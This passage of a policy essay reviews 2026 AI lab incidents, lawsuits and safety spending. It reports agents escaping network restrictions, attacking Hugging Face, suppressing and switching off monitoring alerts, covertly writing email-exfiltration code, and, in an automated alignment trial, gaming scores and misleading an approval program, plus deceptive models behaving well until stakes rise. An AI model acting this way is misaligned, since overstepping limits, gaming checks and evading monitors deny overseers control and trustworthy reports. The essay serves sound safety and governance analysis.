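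Despite the new controls, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions on 20 September and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI's second pause was a response to a much smaller event than the first. A question to a chatbot hurts nobody, but a company that stops after a near miss has a better chance of avoiding the next accident.

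Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case in OpenAI's recent history of a safety test stopping a product before release, and it must have cost the company sales.

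Holding back a release protects customers more than outsiders, though. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale either. Holding back a model does not protect other organizations from a similar attack unless the company also makes its own training and testing safe.

Anthropic also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, it said it had paused its riskier training and halted cyber tests by outside companies. Outside tests are one of the few independent checks on a lab, so halting them also made safety harder to verify.

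### Who finds out about incidents

In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By 17 September, OpenAI had published six more cases under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

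A newer disclosure, from 18 November, describes an agent that wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying the behaviour might be a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions in the text they read. If so, a safety measure created a new hazard. Disclosures like this will make the list of incidents longer even if agents are behaving better, so a company that reports its near misses should not look worse than one that keeps quiet.

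The law does not clearly require such reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model that led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the duty may still apply to some of what happened. Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

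Labs can also let independent investigators work inside them. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, giving them the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but has not met Altman's pledge, because it gives each group only the access its assessment needs.

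Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will look for evidence on four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against the company.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did plan it, its reasoning would give it away.

The first and last of these address what went wrong in July. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not answer.

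OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, even when that information is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

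In the Hugging Face case, for example, if an employee had told Apollo that a team saw agents on the internet in late May, Apollo could have published this only if it found a message or log that proved it, or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, readers would have learned that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider these conditions unacceptable. The conditions are still better than those METR and Redwood had for the July attack, when OpenAI chose the week they could examine.

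### The nonprofits' lawsuit

The four nonprofit groups filed their suit against five AI companies on 12 November. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, begins with the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. It cites press reports that Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and got past a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia.

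The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. If so, the compulsory insurance that Shavell considered could cover only part of the harm.

These statements make it difficult for the companies to claim that they did not know of the danger. But showing that a remedy is affordable is much harder for the nonprofits than it was in the Hugging Face case, because they want the court to stop the companies from developing their most advanced models altogether. A judge could accept that the companies have been careless and still prefer to order particular safeguards.

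Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and that the other companies did not immediately respond. Florida made a narrower request in its own case against OpenAI, asking the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

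### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company signed its agreements with the outside evaluators. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes his office's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June considerably supports that claim. Bonta will find it harder to prove his allegation that a culture of putting growth and speed ahead of safety was also to blame.

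According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as the question to the chatbot. KPBS notes that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

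The state also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has adopted monitoring as a remedy since July, but monitoring can prevent an attack only if the agents cannot interfere with it.

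California wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 for each defendant, too little to give a company of OpenAI's size much reason to change. The court order and the surrender of profits therefore matter far more, unless the court counts a separate violation for every person OpenAI misled.

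OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with Bonta's office. It points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. It also objects that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support OpenAI's complaint that it is not alone, but companies can all be careless in the same way. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled on a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and their owners argued that most other tugs did not either. Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution that is available and cheap. California is suing under different laws, so his ruling does not bind the court,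 but it would be a good answer to a lab that had left its monitors off because other labs did the same.

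## How much labs spend on safety research, and what more would buy

Monitoring more of its tests would have taken OpenAI some computing power and staff time. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either a lab gives to safety, because labs do not publish full accounts. Anthropic's draft prospectus had 261 pages of main text but no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the prospectus, the company warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that the returns are unclear. A company selling shares has little reason to advertise such a trade-off. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the public version of the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

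Even a lab that wanted to publish its spending on safety research would have trouble calculating it, because some work serves both safety and commercial goals. Teaching a model to follow instructions more exactly, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user did not want and also easier to sell. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work only on safety and 300 do mixed work of this kind. Safety's share of the research staff is 10 percent if the lab counts none of the mixed work, 25 percent if it counts half and 40 percent if it counts all of it.

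This also makes a spending rule hard to enforce. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is harder to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

### Computing power, papers and staff

Anthropic has published the most direct figure so far. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it proposed that labs publicly disclose how they divide their computing power, and it reported its own numbers. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company called this conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability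 equally. But one week may not be typical, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure.

Soni adds that safety's share rose to 12 percent in research carried out by AI itself. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12 percent as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the 6 percent figure is safer to use.

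Even 6 percent could be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). If all of that had gone to research, safety's share would have been about $540 million. Much of it served customers, so the real figure was lower. If half went to research, safety received about $270 million, not counting salaries. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, even about the 20 percent of its 2023 computing power that it promised to its superalignment team.

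Counting published papers is one way to measure safety research across several labs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. An AI model sorted them by subject. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent).

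Little of the companies' work dealt with harm after release. In a keyword search, only 4 percent of their papers touched on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or made-up facts. When credit for each paper was divided among its writers, the companies had about nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as flattery. None of the behavioural papers, from companies or universities, covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Sewell Setzer had died more than a year before the count ended.

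*Real-World Gaps* gives two explanations. One is commercial, since publishing evidence of harm may hurt a company's sales or help somebody sue it. The other is the influence of a school of thought that puts the danger in the model itself and worries most about rare catastrophes. Both are plausible, but the count of papers can't distinguish between them. The count also has other limitations. The search looked for particular words in titles and abstracts, including medical terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could easily miss a study of lonely teenagers. Google DeepMind may have been publishing less to keep its discoveries from rivals. The count also gives a paper that took two people a week the same weight as one that took 20 people a year.

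Staff counts are even rougher because they depend on who is included, as Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI and Google's figure for its responsible AI staff both did. They are more useful when the number is close to zero. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including their testing, safety frameworks and openness. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company got a D+ or worse for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very powerful AI.

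These grades are the informed opinions of seven reviewers, who could give each piece of evidence whatever weight they liked. The institute averages their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also campaigns on the subject, and in 2023 it asked labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Ten of the 37 indicators concern what companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more about the same work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The evidence also stops on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C does not reflect how it handled that.

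In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to increase its 6 percent more than fivefold to reach a third, although "ethical use" is broader than the category Anthropic measured. The proposal is a judgement about priorities, and a third may be too much or too little, depending on how large the danger is and how much of it research can remove.

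### What a smaller risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much society should spend on AI safety. He admitted that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", as DT Next reports. According to Gilson (2026), he has two dangers in mind. Someone could use AI to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, or a superhuman AI could do so itself, perhaps without malice.

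Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers put on a life, around $10 million. Let *V* be that value, *r* the risk of death and *e* the share of the risk that a programme removes. The most the programme can be worth to each person is

*V* × *r* × *e*.

Eliminating a 1 percent risk is therefore worth up to $10 million × 0.01 × 1, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 per person a year, which Jones puts at about 5 percent of GDP.

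This is an upper limit on what safety is worth, not an estimate of what it costs. However great the danger, a safety programme is worth nothing unless it reduces the risk. One that removed a fifth of the risk would be worth at most $20,000 a person, or $1,000 a year.

The $10 million may also be too high for a risk this large. Economists estimate it mostly from people's choices about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance.

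Jones also compares AI with the pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 13 percent of GDP. But nobody chose that 4 percent in advance, and people still disagree about whether the loss was justified.

Jones's full model weighs what people could consume now against their chance of surviving to consume later. The main inputs are the size of the risk, how soon it arrives, how much people value their lives and how well spending reduces the risk. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. If a life is valued at $10 million, society should stop adding money when another dollar per person would cut the risk by less than 1 in 10 million, because that reduction is worth less than a dollar. In most of the cases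 Jones tried, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even if people gave no weight to future generations.

The recommended level of spending varies enormously with the inputs. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, describes a case in which spending can halve the risk and society should spend about four times the American defence budget. If the risk is half as large, society should spend 8.3 percent of GDP. If the risk stays the same but spending can remove only 20 percent of it, the figure is 5.9 percent. Giving weight to children and grandchildren raises the figure to 29.5 percent.

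Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, although this is the input that safety researchers should know most about. Other economists have reached large numbers by assuming that the spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year even if experts with low estimates of the danger are right, and calls the present underinvestment "colossal". But the calculation compares a risky future with one in which the money guarantees a good outcome, so it estimates the value of certainty rather than what another safety team could achieve.

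*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them. If it would, *r* is smaller and less spending is justified.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, hundreds of times what Anthropic could have spent on computing for safety research. Labs could not sensibly spend that much on research any time soon. Jones's figure covers anything that reduces the risk, including slower development, so it is not an estimate of how much a lab should spend on research.

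### Would more research help?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single lab's choice in more detail. In his main scenario, the lab uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. It takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that beats the top human experts. If this path has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose about two months' worth of services.

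Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later risk. The lab could also take the computing power from capability research, which would slow its progress and give safety researchers more time before each new level of danger. But the lab would then spend longer at each level, and an accident would have more opportunities to occur. As Gan says, the probabilities come from a conditional scenario and are not estimates. His model assumes that safety research produces useful knowledge at a certain rate, so it cannot show that real research does.

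More safety research would also have done little about many of the failures described so far. OpenAI already had its monitoring software, and Boeing already had a second sensor on every 737 MAX, but both companies lacked safety practice. A lab that spent a third of its budget on safety research could have the same accident if it left its monitors off.

Some safety research has made models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human ratings began partly as a way to make AI do what people want when nobody can write down the goal exactly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model refined this way to those of an unrefined model more than 100 times its size. The technique, which ChatGPT also used, made chatbots more polite and less likely to help criminals, but it also gave companies a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which gave them a reason to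 hurry. Spending on this kind of research can speed up both the danger and the protection against it, and a company would pay for much of it anyway.

Measuring the protection is also difficult. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single score, then checked how closely results on standard safety tests followed it. Several followed it closely, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, so a lab could report progress on safety just by building a stronger model. On tests of dangerous knowledge, stronger models tended to be rated less safe, since they usually know more that could help somebody make a weapon.

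A safety benchmark whose scores rise with general ability still has some value, because a patient who asks for medical advice is safer with a model that makes fewer mistakes. But a higher score does not show that the safety budget achieved anything. For that, a lab needs to show that its model is safer than others of similar ability.

### Automated safety researchers

Money would go further if AI could do some of the research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a trial of this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small, freely available models. The faults included flattery, deception, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests.

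Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's methods and scores before trying again. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

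The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, while an ordinary average would have given it 27 percent.

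For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no treatment on almost every fault in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns. Half an hour of training is unlikely to have made the models much more capable in general, so their behaviour probably did improve.

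Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to suggest methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human suggestion for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison.

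The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, plus the chips, while one person's eight hours of work on a suggestion cost up to $1,200.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 percent for good behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten faults.

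A monitor and a follow-up review caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten built training material that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of their methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

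The trial covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and did not test whether the repairs would survive further training. A fault that appears only after days of work would take far longer to study than one that half an hour of training can change. Chen and colleagues worry that automation could speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability researchers often get quicker feedback.

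*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, an AI's work may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. A lab could then train a more powerful model, wrongly believing it to be safe. The agents in Anthropic's trial already produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so a lab that automates its safety research may need to spend much of the money it saves on checking the results.

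## How well past accidents predict what happens at AI labs

Cheaper safety research will help only if labs act on it, and organisations in other industries often ignored what they already knew. Barkett and colleagues think AI labs are prone to the same failure, because four conditions that came before earlier disasters exist at the labs today:

- production pressure
- false assurance, when people take the absence of an accident as proof of safety
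- structural secrecy, when the division of an organisation into teams and ranks keeps safety information from the people who could act on it
- weak outside oversight

The main cases cited are *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators had become used to handling minor faults with informal workarounds and seldom reported them.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of structural secrecy at an AI lab, because the OpenAI leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the message board that some of their staff had seen. Oversight is also weak, since labs mostly write and enforce their own safety frameworks.

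Barkett and colleagues add that each historical case had only one of the four conditions, while AI has them all. This exaggerates the contrast, because Boeing had all four. It was trying to catch up with Airbus, its test pilot's alarming result did not reach the regulator, and its own staff did much of the certification. It also offered false assurance when, according to Kroll and colleagues, it cited the good record of a similar system on a military tanker, although the MAX's version differed in important ways. The labs may therefore resemble Boeing more closely than Barkett and colleagues suggest, but that does not make them worse than Boeing.

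### Choosing cases because they failed

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which rarely happens unless something has gone badly wrong. They acknowledge that such cases show how the four conditions work but not how often those conditions lead to disaster.

Suppose 100 organisations build dangerous machines, and ten of them, all under production pressure, have disasters. If 80 of the other 90 were also under pressure, then 10 of 90 pressured organisations had disasters, or about 11 percent. If only ten of the others were, the figure is 10 of 20, or half. Someone who studies only the ten disasters cannot tell which is right. In the first case, pressure might even be irrelevant, because all ten disasters would fall among the 90 pressured organisations about a third of the time by chance alone.

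Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered research that applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it has a similar problem.

A fair sample would include every organisation that attempted a comparable task, such as every company that tested driverless cars on public roads. Researchers would measure the pressure on each one from documents written before any accident, without knowing whether one followed. They would learn most from organisations that were under heavy pressure and had no accident, since these might show what protects people.

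The researchers who studied aircraft carriers had the opposite problem, because they chose organisations that had succeeded. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on both that work and Perrow's theory of normal accidents to build a framework for AI risks. Comparing failures with successes can show how they differ, but it cannot show how often organisations fail, because the researchers decide how many of each to include.

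Rose's study of 35 airlines has a fairer sample because it included airlines whether or not they had crashed. But those airlines operated under far stricter federal safety rules than AI labs do.

### How the labs differ

In some ways, the labs are safer than the comparison suggests. They employ many people to study the dangers, and several labs publish warnings about their own products. Barkett and colleagues concede that NASA, Boeing and the nuclear regulator were much less aware of their risks at a similar stage than the labs are. A lab can also withdraw a model from its own computers within days, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, whereas Boeing had to ground a fleet.

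But knowing about a danger protects people only if those who know can stop a launch. Boisjoly knew about the O-rings, and Boeing's test pilot knew about MCAS.

Other differences make the labs more dangerous. NASA had mature procedures, but AI developers are still writing theirs, so a practice that would look reckless in aviation can become normal at a lab. Nobody can measure a model's intentions the way an engineer can measure how deeply gas has burned an O-ring. Most people who know enough to check a frontier model learned by building one, so outside inspectors have less expertise.

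AI is also far more widespread than earlier dangerous machines. *AI Accidents*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that this gives AI many more opportunities to go wrong than space shuttles or nuclear plants had. But wide use also produces evidence of faults faster, since a fault in a chatbot with 800 million weekly users can show up within hours, while the shuttle flew only 135 times in 30 years.

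### Are the labs learning or drifting?

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence that standards are slipping at AI labs. Labs' revised policies and the departures of their safety researchers fit that theory, but they also fit the theory that sensible people are learning as they go. If standards are slipping, a full record of it will exist only after a disaster.

Researchers could partly test whether labs are learning or letting standards slip by collecting every version of the labs' safety policies and comparing the dates of changes with other events. If labs are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings. If standards are slipping, the rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, and clauses about competitors should become permanent.

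The revisions so far are mixed evidence of drift. OpenAI's April 2025 clause and Anthropic's February 2026 policy both loosened a commitment and mentioned competitors, which looks like drift. But Anthropic also cited the limits of its safety tests, so researchers could classify its revision as drift or not.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack on Hugging Face. It called the attack a "warning shot" and later set up a system for disclosing such incidents, according to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. These changes are some evidence that OpenAI learned from the attack, but NASA also tightened its rules after *Challenger* and later lost *Columbia*. It would be better evidence if OpenAI kept the new rules when a rival was about to overtake it.

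Dates alone would be weak evidence that a rival's release prompted a policy change. If rivals release one major model a month on average, at random times, a policy change on any given day has a 63 percent chance of coming within 30 days after a release. Researchers would therefore need to compare many revisions or find documents that explain the decisions.

### Missing research and ignored knowledge

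The table applies the four questions to each case. The last column shows whether the organisation lacked safety research or safety practice. Skipping easy checks counts as a lack of safety practice.

| Case | Hazard known or knowable? | Affordable remedy? | Why not used? | Would it have prevented the harm? | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Yes, from 1816 | Yes: pressure tests, locked valves | Owners bore little of the harm | Much of it | Both |
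| Thalidomide | Nerve damage, yes; birth defects, perhaps | Yes: stop sales | Probably growing sales | Most birth defects | Both |
| Ford Pinto | Yes | Yes: about $15 a car | Probably weight and price targets | Uncertain | Practice |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, from a 1977 incident | Yes: a clear instruction | The warning never reached customers | Quite possibly | Practice |
| Therac-25 | Yes, though not the exact bugs | Almost certainly: interlocks | Overconfidence | At least some of it | Practice |
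| *Challenger* | Yes | Yes: wait for warmth | Managers wanted proof of danger | Probably | Practice |
| *Columbia* | Foam strikes, yes; their full effect, no | Yes: pictures of the wing | Managers wanted proof of need | Perhaps | Both |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes: use the second sensor | Probably underrated the danger | Very probably | Practice |
| Uber, Tempe | Yes | Yes: a second operator | Partly to run more cars | Quite possibly | Practice |
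| Cruise, San Francisco | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Robodebt | Yes, from 2014 | Yes: check fortnightly pay | Promised savings | Yes | Practice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, by 2017 at the latest | Yes: proportionate repayment | Demand for toughness on fraud | Much of it | Practice |
| US medical algorithm | Knowable | Yes: predict health as well as cost | Cost seemed a fair measure of need | Much of the unfairness | Research |
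| Microsoft's image generator | Staff warned of it | Yes: block artists' names | Disputed | No harm shown | Unclear |
| Bing's chatbot | Yes, from tests in India | Yes: shorter conversations | Probably haste | Mostly | Practice |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, in general | Yes: a test for flattery | Trial users liked the update | Probably | Both |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Partly, says a former OpenAI employee | Yes: staff to answer alerts, age limits | Unclear | Unproven | Both |
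| Tumbler Ridge | Staff saw warning signs | Yes: call the police | Managers misjudged the danger | Uncertain | Practice |
| Grok's image editor | Yes | Yes: block such edits | Unclear | Many of the images | Practice |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes: existing monitors | Unclear | Very probably | Practice |
| Tests run by Irregular | Yes | Yes: check the set-up | Human error, time pressure | Probably | Practice |

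Of the 21 cases, 13 lacked only practice, one lacked only research, five lacked both, and two are unclear. Some of these labels are debatable, but the imbalance is large. Only the six cases that lacked research directly support spending more on research. In the 13 that lacked only practice, the money would have done more good spent on tests or on someone with the authority to stop the work.

The American medical algorithm shows why some problems do need research. According to Kroll and colleagues, its developers were already worried about bias. They did not realise that using cost as a measure of illness would hide it, and it took a study to find the problem.

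The table probably exaggerates how often people ignored what they knew, because a disaster with a warning memo attracts more lawyers, investigators and authors than one nobody foresaw. Hindsight adds to this, as CSET notes. For example, Toner (2026) wrote *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* two weeks after the attack, so OpenAI's alert of 27 June is much better evidence that the company could have known.

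Future hazards may also need more research than past ones did. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that labs will need better ones as agents become more capable. It also calls for funding to turn existing research into usable tools, and for changes in how labs are run so that they adopt those tools.

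### AI as a normal technology

Companies in many industries have competed by cutting safety, then stopped. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control. In their account, mining companies, meatpackers and steamboat owners neglected safety because other people suffered the harm, and this ended once regulation made companies pay for it. Steamboats fit this account well, although passengers waited 36 years for an effective law.

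Narayanan and Kapoor also think markets can reward safety. Waymo was careful and now leads in driverless cars, while Uber and Cruise took more risks and dropped out. This is encouraging, but they compare only these three companies and Tesla. If safety had nothing to do with success, the safest of the four would still come first a quarter of the time. Uber and Cruise were also losing a lot of money, so they might have dropped out anyway.

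They accept that social media turned out worse, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a product. It is also hard to trace a user's worsening delusions to a chatbot. A break-in by an AI agent is easier to trace, like a car crash, because the logs can show whose agent did it. Courts and customers may therefore punish that kind of carelessness sooner.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the central claim that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Hospitals and banks adopt new technology slowly, which should leave time to find its faults. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this claim, because the model that led it was never for sale and the harm happened during a test. The later essay on loss of control responds by calling for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and for standards for how the companies govern themselves.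 Barkett and colleagues want something similar, though they expected much more trouble from the start.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself so quickly that comparisons with earlier technologies will no longer apply. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a technology can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) replies that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are closer at hand. The 2026 incidents support this reply so far, since ordinary precautions would have stopped several of them. But none of the past accidents involved a machine that could redesign itself, so they cannot show what would happen with such a machine.

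### Learning by gradual release

Releasing a model to a small group of users first can limit the damage from faults the lab has not foreseen. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 30,000 users would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it and would harm about three people. Releasing the same model to 800 million people would harm about 80,000.

Tests before release cannot fully replace such a trial. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors had noticed.

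But a trial reveals only harm that appears quickly and that somebody recognises as harm. The small group that first tried OpenAI's flattering update liked it. A trial can also endanger people who never agreed to take part, as Uber's did.

Barkett and colleagues support gradual release if the lab requires evidence of safety before each new stage and the person who can halt the release does not answer to the managers who want to ship it. A lab that did not require this evidence would reverse the burden of proof, as NASA's managers did before *Challenger*'s launch.

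Deception is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI system to prove itself in unimportant work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. But a deceptive model that could tell the two apart might behave well until the stakes were high. If it did, the lab could not use its early record to distinguish it from an honest model. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that labs can work on, and they note that AI also helps to detect it. They may be right, but reports that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning suggest that labs have not solved it.

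Gradual release also works only if people survive the failures. Suppose each new generation of models has a 1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 18 percent, and nobody could use what they learned from it. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts there will be another warning as clear before it is too late, because future agents could be better at hiding what they have done.

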